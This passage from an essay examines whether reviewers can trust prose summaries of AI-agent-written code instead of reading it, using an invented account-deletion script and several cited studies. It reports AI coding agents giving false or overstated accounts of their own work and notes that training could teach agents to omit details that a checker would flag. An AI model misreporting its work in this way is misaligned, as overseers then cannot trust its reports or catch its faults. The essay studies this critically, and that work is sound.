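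The 89% figure suggests that few reviewers accept AI comments blindly, but it counts people who reported checking comments and doesn't show how many comments they checked. A review comment also usually concerns a particular place in the code, so a reviewer can confirm it without reading the rest. For example, a reviewer could verify a comment about the deletion script's missing waiting period without looking at how the script handles login dates. Respondents' most common complaint about AI reviews was omissions, with 54% reporting that AI comments missed important issues at least half the time.

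Some developers had gone beyond using AI as a guide. One interviewee described reading AI explanations in place of code, saying that "a majority of code changes become more black box" as a result, and was looking for a way to keep understanding the details. In the survey, 46% worried at least half the time that their own review was insufficient after they had relied on AI. Another interviewee had built a review agent but hesitated to let it work unattended, because reviewing was his main way of knowing what was happening in the product.

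The company's developers had reasons to read less code. In the survey, 47% said that at least half the time they met oversized changes, 41% said they felt pressure to review faster that often, and 35% said they reviewed less thoroughly than they wished that often. Among those who could compare their work with the period before AI-assisted coding, 47% said their reviews now fell short of what they wanted more often than before, and 19% said this happened less often. One interviewee "no longer had patience to sit and read line by line".

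Reviewers may also be reading less code on purpose. Seventy-one percent of respondents said their reviews had shifted towards higher-level concerns, such as a change's design and purpose, and a good summary may be enough to judge a design. But a low-level line of code can contain a high-level decision. In the script, a default date determines whether paying customers are deleted, which is a decision for management.

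Most respondents thought AI had improved the quality and speed of their reviews. Yet Newman and colleagues found that people who used it for reviewing had slightly more trouble keeping up than people who didn't. They suggest that heavy workloads lead people to adopt AI. If so, we would expect reviewers to rely more on summaries when they have little time to check them.

About 9% of the people emailed gave usable answers, and 6% finished the survey, so people with strong views on AI may be overrepresented. The answers are also self-reports from one company that encourages AI use. Nearly all the respondents were software engineers reviewing pull requests, but someone who can't read code has far more reason to depend on a summary.

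### Explanations in place of code

The 14 scientists O'Brien interviewed had less training in software. Four of them said they used a model's explanations to decide whether its code was usable. One was the participant who asked the model what it had changed so as not to have to look through the code. Another adopted a suggested function partly because the model "gave a good paragraph about it". A third asked about an unfamiliar function and was satisfied once the explanation made sense.

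O'Brien calls this strategy circular. The explanation comes from the same source as the code, and it is unverified until someone checks it against another source, such as the official documentation. Several of the scientists had turned to a model because they found documentation hard to use.

All four also described running the code and inspecting the results, but O'Brien doesn't list any of them among the five participants who read code line by line. They apparently relied on the model's explanation and the program's output, and skipped much of the code. This can work for a chart, because the scientist can discard a bad one and try again. With the deletion script, the output would come too late to prevent a mistake unless the company arranges a dry run, because the script produces its first output after it has deleted the accounts.

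Logs from one of the four show what a reader can miss this way. The researcher had two pieces of code, written by a former colleague, for checking whether participants in an online experiment were paying attention. One told participants to turn up the volume and try again, while the other didn't mention the volume and allowed up to two more attempts. Choosing between them was a decision about how to run the experiment, but when she asked ChatGPT which one to use, it recommended one for its style and error handling. The recommended version then appeared in her script.

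The interviews can't show how common this is, and they date from 2024, when most of the scientists were copying code out of a chat window. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes a more recent example, twelve weeks of development at a small financial technology company where agents wrote most of the code. When asked about their reviews, one of the company's two professional engineers said, "I usually read a good part of the diff, but not every line." (A diff lists the lines that a change adds or removes.) Review agents read the diff, ran the tests and drafted a review, and the engineer then decided whether the agents' findings were valid.

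This engineer left the line-by-line reading to agents and automatic checks, and relied on the agents' findings instead of reading some of the code. But the engineer also tested those findings against real data. In one case, a test failed three of the five times the engineer ran it, although the automatic check had passed. The other engineer, who reported reading more of the code, also found reviews most useful when they tested a change against something outside the diff, such as extreme values.

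A careful review can therefore include reading an agent's findings in place of some code. But Manji points out that a person who checks the agent's findings may miss whatever the agent missed. Only two engineers answered, and Manji was their manager, so they may have described their habits favourably.

### Approving without reading the code

Manji's records also come closest to measuring how often reviewers approve code from a summary alone. The company required someone other than the author to approve each change. In the two weeks from 3 October 2026, 263 changes entered the main version of its code, not counting routine updates by bots. For 71 of them (27%), the only valid approval came from an agent using the account of Manji, the technical lead.

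An agent reviewed the engineers' changes, made sure the tests had passed and submitted the approval. Sometimes Manji had made the decision himself, and sometimes he had left it to the agent. He kept no record of who had decided, and the code-hosting site GitHub displayed every approval as his. The 71 could include changes he read, changes he approved based on an agent's summary, and changes the agent approved without anyone reading even a summary.

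The engineers' own approvals are also hard to interpret. One engineer approved eight linked parts of a redesign within ten minutes, each with a written review of several hundred characters. Together, the parts changed 1,325 lines in 56 files. Review agents usually drafted that engineer's reviews, but the engineer could have read the code earlier in the day, so the timing proves little.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents for *From Delegation to Action Approval*. They found that 52% carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, and 56% inspected diffs. Half agreed that they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. That figure doesn't measure reliance on summaries, because people can read every line of a program without understanding it, and the survey didn't establish what these respondents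 had read before approving.

Wu and colleagues also asked about approving an agent's actions, such as running destructive commands or reading files that contain passwords. Among the careful code reviewers, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Approving a code plan involves both judging code and permitting an action. If people treat the request as a permission prompt, they may review the code less carefully than they usually do.

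Respondents who inspected diffs were less likely to approve four of the seven kinds of action without close review, including destructive commands. Diffs may help by giving people something concrete to check, but these respondents may also be more careful in general.

Public records from GitHub cover many more changes, but in less detail. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* that in mid-2025 more than half of the agent-written pull requests that projects accepted had no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14%, roughly the same as for changes written by people. However, the developer who had set the agent to work was the only person to examine 40.1% of agent-written pull requests, while the comparable figure for human-written ones was 21.5%. Whether independent review seems more or less common for agents' work than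 for people's depends on how researchers classify that developer.

A recorded review also shows only that someone commented or approved, not what they read beforehand. Agarwal and colleagues took their 3,100 opinions from articles and Reddit threads, where practitioners describe overloaded reviewers as "skimming, not reading". Those writers were making arguments, sometimes to sell a product, and skimming code is different from reading a summary in place of the code.

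None of these studies measured how often people approve code after reading only a summary. To find out, researchers would have to log what reviewers open before they approve, or track their eye movements while they have both a summary and the code in front of them. Khojah and colleagues tracked reviewers' eye movements to compare how they read code with and without an AI label, but did not examine how reviewers divided their attention between code and an explanation.

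### Reviewers who say they check more

Other reviewers say that AI has made them more thorough. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries about pull requests that appeared to be largely AI-written. They asked which review practices people had adopted or dropped since such pull requests became common. Of the 200 substantive answers, 125 (62.5%) described deeper checking, such as running the code locally, inspecting its tests or trying unusual cases. One respondent had "stopped glancing over boilerplate and test additions" and now examined them with particular care, because generated tests can look thorough while missing important cases.

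Many respondents were also wary of polished prose, and 65% were more likely to postpone or skip a review if the description was vague or generic AI text. The researchers also asked about a change that had passed its automatic tests and was meant to reorganise the code without affecting its behaviour. If a person had written the change, 52% said they would probably accept it without further explanation, compared with 20% if AI had written it. The survey's design may explain part of this gap, because the question about AI always came second and specifically mentioned additional human explanation.

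These answers are compatible with Newman and colleagues' findings, because a reviewer can use an explanation to find the risky part of a change and then test that part thoroughly. In Rahman and colleagues' survey, 57% wanted a clear description before starting a review, so they were using prose to decide whether and how to read the code. Another 18 of the 200 answers described using AI for a preliminary review or to sort changes, in some cases so that people could concentrate on design and risk.

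The two surveys also reached people in different situations. Rahman and colleagues recruited partly from open-source projects, where reviewers often deal with strangers whose work they have no reason to trust. Newman and colleagues surveyed developers who were reviewing code inside their own company. Someone reviewing a plan from an agent they use every day is probably more like the company developers, and may check less.

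People may also overestimate how thoroughly they review code, as Khojah and colleagues' participants did. They spent longer on code labelled as AI-written but apparently didn't read it more closely. Some of the deeper checking reported in Rahman and colleagues' survey may likewise have been extra time rather than closer reading, although people are less likely to be mistaken about having run a program than about having read it closely.

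### When the approval screen shows a list of phases

A product's design can encourage reviewers to rely on a summary by showing it by default. In Claude Code's dynamic workflows, the agent writes a JavaScript program that directs other agents. Before the program runs, the command-line version lists the planned phases, and the user can run the program, cancel it, or choose "View raw script" to read it first. In the desktop app, according to Anthropic's documentation, the approval card shows the workflow's name, the phases and a warning about token use. The card has buttons to allow the run once, allow it always or deny it, but the documentation mentions none for reading the script.

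Here is how the account deletion might look as a workflow, in an invented and simplified example:

```
export const meta = {
  name: "clear-old-accounts",
  description: "Warn inactive customers and remove their accounts",
  phases: [{ title: "Find inactive accounts" },
           { title: "Warn customers" },
           { title: "Delete accounts" }]
}

phase("Find inactive accounts")
const list = await agent("List accounts with no login for 365 days. " +
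                         "Treat a missing login date as very old.")
phase("Warn customers")
await agent("Send the inactivity warning to: " + list)
phase("Delete accounts")
await agent("Delete these accounts: " + list)
```

The `meta` block at the top describes the workflow, and the lines below carry it out. Each `phase()` line puts the agents that follow it under a heading in the progress display. Anthropic doesn't specify where the approval prompt gets its list of phases, but `meta` is the likely source. The block can contain only fixed values, so Claude Code could read the phases from it without running the program.

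In that case, the reviewer would see "Find inactive accounts", "Warn customers" and "Delete accounts". This list is almost the original prose plan split into lines, and it leaves the same questions unanswered. Someone who opened the script could see that the deletion begins as soon as the agent sending the warnings finishes, and could ask about the instruction on missing dates.

Nothing in the documentation suggests that the list has to match what the program does. Anthropic instructs people who edit a saved workflow to use exactly the same titles in `meta` and in the `phase()` lines, but the program still runs if they don't. A phase missing from the list gets its own heading in the progress display, which the user sees only after approving. The documentation describes no check that the agents under a heading do what the heading suggests. Such a check might not help here, because the titles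 in the example match and none is false, but they leave out details the reviewer needs.

Some safeguards remain. The user's permission rules still apply to the agents' actions, so an attempt to delete an account might trigger a separate approval request. However, Anthropic recommends allowing the necessary tools in advance to avoid interruptions during long runs. Users can let Claude Code run a particular saved workflow without asking again, but the command-line prompt doesn't offer this option for a script the agent has just written. Claude Code also saves every script to a file, so people can read it later or compare it with one from an earlier run.

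A short list may well suit many of the tasks that Anthropic suggests, such as researching a question or searching a large program for bugs, because the user mostly needs to know roughly what will happen and would probably skim a long program. But when a plan deletes accounts, the same prompt still makes it easiest to approve based on the summary alone, since reading the code takes an extra step. The documentation has no figures on how often users take that step. Even counting every user who opens the script would overstate how many read it, since some will only glance at it.

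## How far can a summary of code be trusted, and does relying on it cancel the benefit?

A reviewer who approves a script from its summary alone can catch a fault only if the summary shows it and the reviewer recognises it as a fault. Suppose the deletion script comes with the summary "Warns inactive customers, then deletes their accounts." This is true if "inactive" is understood as the script defines it. But the reviewer can't tell from the summary that there is no waiting period, or what happens to customers without a login date.

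### False, incomplete and uninformative summaries

A summary can mislead by being false, by leaving something out, or by being too general to help. The deletion script could have a summary of each kind:

| Summary | Kind | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| "Warns customers who have not logged in for a year, and deletes the accounts of those who do not respond." | False | The script never checks for a response. |
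| "Finds accounts whose last login was more than 365 days ago, sends each a warning and deletes it at once." | Incomplete | It omits the rule about missing login dates. |
| "Warns inactive customers, then deletes their accounts." | True but uninformative | It would fit a script that waits a month and spares the 37 paying customers equally well. |

The false summary is the easiest to expose, because a reader who looks for the code that handles responses won't find any. A reader can find the gap in the incomplete summary only by checking it against every line of the script, which is most of the work a summary is meant to save. The uninformative summary doesn't conflict with the script, so the reader has to realise that "inactive" stands for a decision and ask what that decision was.

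Checks for accuracy therefore catch only some misleading summaries. *ReFEree* (2026), a method for evaluating model-written code summaries, looks for statements that conflict with the code. By design, it doesn't assess completeness, on the grounds that a false statement can mislead developers however thorough the rest of the summary is. That priority is sensible, but the vaguest summary in the table would pass this check.

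True but uninformative descriptions already cause trouble in approval prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) traced 31 of 290 problem reports partly to prompts that didn't tell the user what a command would do to their files. For example, a prompt asking to run `python3 setup.py` is accurate and looks routine, but a user who agrees to it authorises whatever `setup.py` contains.

### Whether a summary follows the code

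*Using Mutation-Analysis to Examine an LLM's Ability to Summarize Code* (Khatib, Vasilescu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models describe what a program does or what such programs usually do. The researchers asked a model to explain a program in plain English, made one small change that altered the program's behaviour, and asked for another explanation in a fresh session. A person then compared the two explanations, and the model passed if the comparison revealed the change.

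One program stored numbers in a heap, which keeps the smallest number at the front, and had a function that returned the first number. When the researchers changed the function to return the last number, GPT-4 still described it as returning the smallest.

Researchers made three changes to each of 50 short programs written by people. GPT-4's summaries reflected 49.3% of the 150 changes, and GPT-5.2's reflected 85.3%. GPT-4 did far worse on complex programs. In another set of 12 programs with 324 changes, its summaries reflected 76.5% of the changes for single functions, 33.3% for programs with one class (a bundle of data and related functions), 28.4% for programs with several classes, and 17.3% for programs that also ran several tasks at once. The researchers tested GPT-5.2 only on the short programs, so it's unclear how much of this decline remains in newer models.

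Some of GPT-4's failed summaries were too general to mention the part that had changed. Others described the original behaviour, apparently because the code resembled a familiar algorithm and GPT-4 described that algorithm instead. Text inside a program could also mislead the model. One function printed customers' names and wallet balances. After it was changed to print the contents of their shopping carts, with the label "Wallet:" left in place, GPT-4 still described wallet balances. The deletion script contains a similar label, "inactivity_warning", which could lead a model to describe everyone who receives the message as inactive.

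GPT-5.2 missed 12 of the 50 changes that removed, repeated or reordered a statement, but only 4 of the 50 that altered a value. The missing month in the deletion script is more like a removed statement. For about half of the changes it caught, GPT-5.2 also described the code as wrong, using words such as "bug". Errors are easier to recognize in a standard algorithm, because the model has seen many correct versions. One company's policy on old accounts has no standard version, so `or VERY_OLD` would probably stand out less.

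The 85.3% figure also overstates how well a summary would serve a reviewer. The person judging GPT-5.2's summaries belonged to the team that had made the changes, and could compare two summaries. A reviewer has only one summary and doesn't know whether it leaves anything out. On the other hand, the changes were arbitrary, so a summary could fail the test by omitting a detail that few readers would want.

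Even full documentation of a program's behaviour can leave some faults hidden. *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming* (2026) reports how many faults in programs by two models a person could recognise from such documentation, written in prose, without knowing the details of Python. The figures were 156 of 191 faults for DeepSeek and 169 of 203 for Opus, slightly more than 80% for each. The faults included programs that filtered out records the user expected to keep, which is close to the deletion script's mistake. A short summary would presumably reveal fewer faults.

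Models do much better when someone gives them a requirement to check. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) asked six models whether short programs met their written requirements. The models accepted only about 1% of the faulty programs. When Farrag also asked for an explanation and a fix, other models judged that 99.5% of the explanations for correctly rejected programs identified the planted fault.

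However, the models raised some false alarms, rejecting 3.7% of the correct programs when they gave only a verdict and 5.9% when they also had to explain and fix the fault. These figures exclude programs labelled correct that turned out to be faulty. Farrag examined the programs that models had rejected despite their "correct" label and found 39 more with real faults. In 29 of those cases, a model had already identified the fault.

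Asking a model whether the script waits a month before deleting an account should therefore be much more reliable than asking what the script does. But someone has to state the requirement first, and the company in the example never wrote its requirements down, though a model might guess some of them.

### Descriptions of real changes

Tests with small planted changes can show what summaries miss, but they don't measure how often agents describe their everyday work badly. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) examined 23,247 pull requests from five coding agents and classified 406 of the descriptions (1.7%) as highly inconsistent with the code. The rate ranged from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot.

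This seems reassuring, but the researchers' measure doesn't test what the code does. It gives each description a score from 0 to 1:

*score = 0.3 × length match + 0.4 × file match + 0.3 × task match*

The length match is high if the description's length suits the size of the change. The file match is high if the change includes the kinds of file the description mentions, such as tests. The task match is high if the description's wording suits the type of task, such as fixing a bug. A score below 0.61 counts as highly inconsistent.

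A pull request containing the deletion script would probably score well with the description "Warns inactive customers, then deletes their accounts." One sentence is not obviously too short for a dozen lines of code, it doesn't mention any type of file that the change leaves untouched, and it sounds like a new feature. A false description, such as "Warns inactive customers, then deletes their accounts a month later," would probably score just as well.

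Gong and colleagues tested the score against their own judgment of 600 pull requests. It found 54.8% of the descriptions they considered misaligned, and 74.2% of those it flagged were misaligned. If the same rates applied to the whole collection, the true share would be about 2.4%:

*1.7% × 0.742 ÷ 0.548 ≈ 2.4%* (using the unrounded 1.75%)

This correction is rough because the researchers chose the 600 to cover the full range of scores. They also counted partly misaligned descriptions as aligned, so the corrected figure still leaves out many incomplete summaries.

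They sorted 432 partly or wholly misaligned descriptions by hand. The most common problem, in 45.4% of them, was a claim about changes the agent had not made. Another 22.0% left out significant changes, and 18.8% contained only placeholders or generic text. These roughly correspond to false, incomplete and uninformative summaries. The proportions don't show how common each problem is in general, because most of the 432 came from pull requests that the score had flagged, and the score is bad at detecting omissions in a plausible description.

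Gong and colleagues also found that projects accepted 28.3% of the pull requests with highly inconsistent descriptions, compared with 80.0% of the rest. This gap doesn't show that reviewers usually notice a bad description, because 234 of the 406 inconsistent pull requests came from Copilot, and projects accepted only 8 of those. Some may have been unfinished, since the researchers advise reviewers to look for empty changes and markers such as "[WIP]" (work in progress). For the other four agents together, a bad description was still associated with rejection, but the researchers' figures imply that projects accepted about 62% of the pull requests with highly inconsistent descriptions, compared with 82% of the rest.

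Another comparison appears to favour agents. Ogenrwot and Businge (2026), in *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code*, measured how similar pull request descriptions were to the code changes they described. Agents' descriptions scored slightly higher than people's on every measure. On one, which compares numerical representations of the texts' meaning, agents averaged 0.94 and people 0.93.

Such a measure can show that a description is about the right subject, but removing the words "after 30 days" from a description of the deletion script would probably barely change its score. Gong and colleagues tried a similar measure with a different model. It flagged 60% of all pull requests, but only 8.3% of those it flagged in their test sample were misaligned. The small advantage for agents is therefore weak evidence that their descriptions are accurate.

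### Whether readers notice

Even a summary that shows a fault helps only if the reader notices it. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) studied how well people judge assertions and whether prose explanations help. In each task, participants read a short function, a description of its purpose and a model-written assertion about the function's result, then decided whether the assertion was correct. The participants were 86 Python programmers, about two thirds of them professional developers.

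Participants recognised 73.9% of the correct assertions but only 49.0% of the incorrect ones. They did better than guessing but leaned towards approval, accepting about half of the incorrect assertions. Their confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong. Experience with programming, Python or assertions did not predict their accuracy.

The biggest gap came from a function that returns the numbers two lists have in common, each listed once. If the first list contained 1 twice and the second contained it once, one incorrect assertion required two 1s in the result, so it raised an error when the function correctly returned one. Only 10% of those who saw this assertion recognised that it was wrong, while 92% of those who saw the correct version approved it. To catch the mistake, a reader has to think of a list with repeats, much as a reviewer of the deletion script has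 to think of a customer without a login date.

Some assertions came with a prose comment that matched the assertion exactly, was stricter, was looser or contradicted it. Overall, comments made no significant difference to accuracy, and even exact ones didn't help. The harmful comments were the looser, or incomplete, ones, which left out a condition that the assertion contained. Participants were right 54.3% of the time with these comments and 62.7% with no comment. That difference may be due to chance, but they did significantly worse with incomplete comments than with exact ones. They were also more confident with an incomplete comment than with none (4.25 against 3.99).

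The participants could always see the code, so the experiment tested prose as a guide to code, not as a replacement for it. The tasks were single functions, and the assertions and comments came from older models. Still, if programmers overlook a mistake when they have both the code and an accurate explanation, they may also miss a fault that a summary shows.

In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026), software engineers trusted an AI reviewer more when it explained more, but their trust did not correlate with how often they followed its recommendations.

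*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence about approving an agent's actions. Eighty volunteers acted as reviewers. Each made 12 decisions, and in half of them the agent's proposed action broke a restriction the user had set. In one example, the agent asked to send a file to an approved auditor, but had built the file from invoice details the user didn't want to share. Twenty volunteers used each version of the approval screen.

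| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe actions approved | Harmless actions approved |
|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% |
| Those details, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% |
| The same facts, with the action's consequence spelled out | 24.2% | 85.8% |

The short descriptions were true but left out facts reviewers needed, and reviewers approved more than half of the unsafe actions. Most of the improvement came from adding facts. Stating the consequence may have helped further, but the difference from the full log could be due to chance. Even when they were shown the consequence, reviewers approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe actions.

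Every statement of consequences in this experiment was accurate. Hossain and colleagues say researchers still need to test whether reviewers catch deliberately wrong or incomplete summaries.

### The effect of relying on summaries

These results make it possible to estimate whether reliance on summaries leads reviewers to miss more faults. Suppose a script has one fault. Let *q* be the share of reviews that rest on the summary alone and *c* the chance that a reviewer who reads the code catches the fault. Let *s* be the chance that the summary shows the fault and *d* the chance that a reader of the summary then notices it. The overall chance of catching the fault is:

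*(1 − q) × c + q × s × d*

If everyone read the code, the chance would be *c*. Reliance on summaries therefore reduces it by:

*q × (c − s × d)*

Relying on summaries makes review worse only if *s × d* is smaller than *c*. It improves review if a summary shows a fault so clearly that its readers notice the fault more often than readers of the code do.

The best available figures for *s* are Khatib and colleagues' 0.85 for GPT-5.2 and 0.49 for GPT-4. The other values here are assumptions. A *c* of 0.5 is consistent with the Java experiment, in which about half of the participants found each planted fault. A *d* of 0.6 is somewhat more pessimistic than Hossain and colleagues' finding that reviewers refused 76% of the unsafe actions when they saw the consequence spelled out on screen. The reviewers also refused 14% of the harmless actions, so some of their refusals of unsafe ones probably reflected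 general caution.

The value of 0.8 for *q* is assumed, to represent heavy reliance, because nobody has measured how often reviewers approve code from a summary alone. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), 25.0% of 116 survey respondents said they read every line of AI-written code before running it, but the others may have read most of it.

With a summary from the better model, the calculation is:

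*0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.85 × 0.6 ≈ 0.51*

The table compares this with other summaries:

| Chance that the summary shows the fault (*s*) | *s × d* | Chance of catching the fault |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 (GPT-5.2's rate on short programs) | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 0.49 (GPT-4's rate on the same programs) | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| 0 (the summary never shows the fault) | 0 | 0.10 |

With the better summaries, reviewers catch as many faults as they would by always reading the code, but with the worse ones they catch about a third fewer. The break-even value of *s* is 0.5 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.83, so GPT-5.2's rate is only just high enough. The comparison of two summaries overstates that rate, so reviewers who rely on summaries could easily catch fewer faults than if they always read the code. If *s* were 0.75, for example, the chance of catching the fault would be 0.46.

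The last row applies to "Warns inactive customers, then deletes their accounts." This summary shows neither fault, so *s* is 0 for both, however good the model's summaries are on average. Under the formula, only the 20% of reviewers who read the code could catch the faults, although a cautious reader of the summary might ask about a waiting period anyway. The loss is greatest for faults that are obvious in the code. If 90% of programmers would notice the deletion directly under the warning, relying on this summary would reduce the chance of catching that fault from 0.90 to 0.18.

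The formula also treats *q* as independent of the code, but reviewers turn to summaries more often for large or unfamiliar changes. Models may summarise such code less well, but people also find fewer faults in it. If *c* fell to 0.2 and *s* to 0.5, *s × d* would be 0.3, so relying on the summary would still be better than reading the code. For someone who can't read code, *c* is close to 0 and even a mediocre summary is an improvement, although non-programmers often miss flaws in accurate prose accounts too.

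Reading both the summary and the code looks like the obvious answer. If a reviewer's chances of catching the fault in each were independent, the combined chance with the better summaries would be:

*1 − (1 − 0.5) × (1 − 0.51) ≈ 0.76*

But Kaufman and colleagues' participants read both the code and the prose, and gained nothing measurable from the prose. This suggests that the chances of noticing a fault in each aren't independent. A person who doesn't think of repeated numbers while reading the code probably won't think of them while reading an explanation either. A fault may also be hard to see in both texts for the same reason, for example because the reader doesn't know that some paying customers never log in.

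### What remains when nobody reads the code

Someone who reads only a summary of a code plan catches fewer faults than a careful reader of the code, but that doesn't necessarily make the code plan worse than a prose plan. To judge that, we should compare the summary reader with a reviewer who gets the plan only in prose. In the deletion example, the summary and the original prose plan are almost the same sentence, so the code makes the plan no more legible to someone who reads only the summary.

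Automatic checks still work even if nobody opens the script. Suppose a check has an even chance of catching a fault that the summary hides, independently of the reviewer. In the worst case in the table, it would raise the overall chance from 0.10 to 0.55:

*1 − (1 − 0.5) × (1 − 0.10) = 0.55*

A person who relies on summaries may not find out that a check never ran. Farrag discovered that the tests in a published set of programs defined their assertions but never called them. All 533 supposedly correct programs passed, as did 252 programs labelled faulty. Someone who read only "all tests passed" would have had no reason to suspect that the assertions had never run.

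The script is also a record. If paying customers complain that their accounts have disappeared, the company can find `or VERY_OLD` in the script and work out which other customers it affected. It can also compare the script with the summary that the reviewer saw, to find out whether the summary was false or the reviewer should have asked more questions. With a prose plan, the company would have to reconstruct the agent's interpretation from a log of its actions, if one exists. The company can't restore deleted accounts from the script, but it can use the script to avoid making the same mistake next year.

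A script approved from a summary could be worse than a prose plan in one respect. An agent following a prose plan might stop if it noticed that a customer on the list was still paying, but a script can't. If neither a person nor a machine checks the script before it runs, the company loses the agent's chance to use common sense and gets nothing in return before the accounts are gone.

### Agents that summarise their own plans

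The calculation assumes that a summary is equally likely to reveal any fault. This is doubtful if the agent that wrote the script also writes the summary, because both can contain the same mistake. O'Brien called it circular to judge code by such an explanation. An agent that wrongly treats customers without a login date as inactive will probably do so in both the script and the summary.

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports by agents on their completed work against records of the agents' actions. In 37.24% of the reports, at least one claim was false or unsupported by the records. This is more than 20 times Gong and colleagues' figure for pull requests, but the two measure different things. Yang and colleagues counted a report as unfaithful if it contained even one such claim, and the reports they could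 test contained nearly six claims on average. They also counted overconfident claims that might have been true.

In a separate analysis of 339 claims that agents had withdrawn after a user objected, 69.3% overstated what the agent had achieved. One agent reported that its code filtered certain sessions out of a list before displaying it. The code contained a filter, and the tests passed, but under one condition the program skipped the step that collected the information the filter needed, so the filter removed nothing. A reviewer who looked for the filter would have found it and might well have believed the report.

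Developers often complain that coding agents misreport their work. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, collected 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected or objected to a coding agent's work. In 22.58% of them, the agent had misreported what it had done. Problems became less frequent overall during the study period, but the share that involved misreporting grew. The study includes only cases that developers noticed, so it doesn't measure how many false reports people believed.

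The errors also tend to overstate success. *AgentSWE* (2026) examined the final reports of agents that had built or improved other agents. All nine reports that the records didn't support claimed that the work was complete, while the records contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. With so few reports the pattern is tentative, but it suggests that a reviewer can trust an agent more when it admits a problem than when it says there isn't one.

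These findings concern work that an agent has already done. Before a script runs, the agent has no results to exaggerate, so its summary may be more accurate, though it can still describe what it meant the script to do rather than what the script does. A separate model could summarize the script without being told what the agent intended, but the script would still contain the agent's names and comments. If the agent named a function `inactive`, the second model might repeat that word without checking the rule the function applies, just as GPT-4 based its description of wallet balances on a leftover label.

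Training could make this problem harder to see. Yang and colleagues warn that rewarding agents only for avoiding false claims would encourage them to leave things out. An agent could then learn to replace "deletes accounts after a month's wait", which a checker would mark as false, with "warns inactive customers, then deletes their accounts", which the checker would accept.

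## Can code and prose be combined so that the benefit survives?

When an agent describes its own script, the description may repeat the agent's mistakes, and a reviewer who reads only the description gains little from the code. Several research groups have tried to produce prose that stays closer to what the script does. Some use fixed rules to generate it from the finished code, some have a model write it without telling the model what the code was for, and some attach it to particular lines.

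### A readable layer over the code

Donald Knuth introduced literate programming in 1984 as a way to write a program and its explanation together. One tool produced a document for people to read, and another produced the code to run. The programmer wrote the explanation, so it could be wrong about the code. *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming*, from researchers at the University of Hong Kong, describes a system that produces the readable document from the code instead.

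The first translates Python into a restricted form of English. It splits the program into its grammatical parts and applies a fixed rule to each kind of part. For the deletion script, the result might look something like this:

```
For each account in accounts.list_all():
    last_login = account.last_login, or VERY_OLD if that is missing
    If last_login < CUTOFF:
        Send the inactivity warning to account.email
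        Delete the account with account.id
        deleted = deleted + 1
```

Fixed rules translate the loop, the condition and the order of the steps into English, so no model can leave them out. Calls to outside functions are harder because there are too many for fixed rules to cover and their names can be obscure, so a model writes a short verb phrase for each call, using the function's documentation where there is any. If it wrote "close the account" for a function that permanently erases the account, it would mislead the reader about the most important step. The researchers did not separately test whether the English matches the code, reasoning that the rules guarantee most of the match.

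The second component finds the lines that need a person's attention. It breaks the request and the English version of the code into small pieces and links the pieces that correspond. A model then looks for conflicts, pieces with no counterpart, and details the request leaves open. It turns each into a question, which the user sees beside the relevant lines. For the deletion script, one question might be: "The request does not mention accounts with no login date. The program treats them as very old and deletes them. Is that intended?" This question is much more likely than a phrase about 1970 in the middle of a paragraph to remind the head of accounts of the customers who never log in.

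The system could still fail to notice that the waiting period is absent, because "then delete" in the request has an obvious counterpart in the script. On general programming tasks, many of the remaining failures involved operations the request never mentioned.

The third component runs after the user has approved the English. A model checks that the program uses library functions correctly, and a separate tool searches for inputs that would break any assertion in the approved text. That search could check for a 30-day wait, but only if the text included it.

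Depending on the model and benchmark, the share of programs that passed all their tests rose from 28.7–73.2% to 65.4–93.5% with this system. However, another model simulated the user in those experiments, and it was given the correct solution. Eight people, half of them with little programming experience, also tried this system and three others, using each on two tasks for which the model's first program had been wrong. The success rate with these real users fell between those for the two models with simulated users. Participants rated this system the best of the four for finding problems and understanding the code.

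That makes only 16 attempts per system. Every program was faulty to begin with, so the study also couldn't show whether people would introduce errors into a correct one, as participants in He and colleagues' study did when they edited correct prose plans.

Answering the questions also takes time. With GPT-5.4, the system asked about 9 questions per general programming task and 86 per task on a benchmark of long financial programs. Between 55% and 66% of the questions led to a change in the code, so a reviewer would often just confirm that nothing was wrong. Someone who faces 86 questions may start answering them without reading carefully, like the testers who approved dangerous commands.

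Still, the questions seem to matter at least as much as the readable text. In tests with a simulated user, GPT-5.4's success rate on the harder general tasks fell from 91.9% to 72.3% when the researchers removed the links between the request and the English version. The English remained, but the system was worse at finding which parts to ask about.

### Translating back without seeing the request

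Reading the request can bias a model that checks a formal text against it, because a reader who has just seen "sort a list" expects to find sorting. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) uses back-translation to avoid this, dividing the work between two models. One translates the formal text into plain English without seeing the request. The other compares that English with the request and decides whether they mean the same thing.

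One test request was to remove the front element of a list. The formal text specified a list running from the first element to the second-to-last. The first model, which had not been given the request, wrote that the result contained all the elements except the last. The second model detected that the last element had been removed instead of the first.

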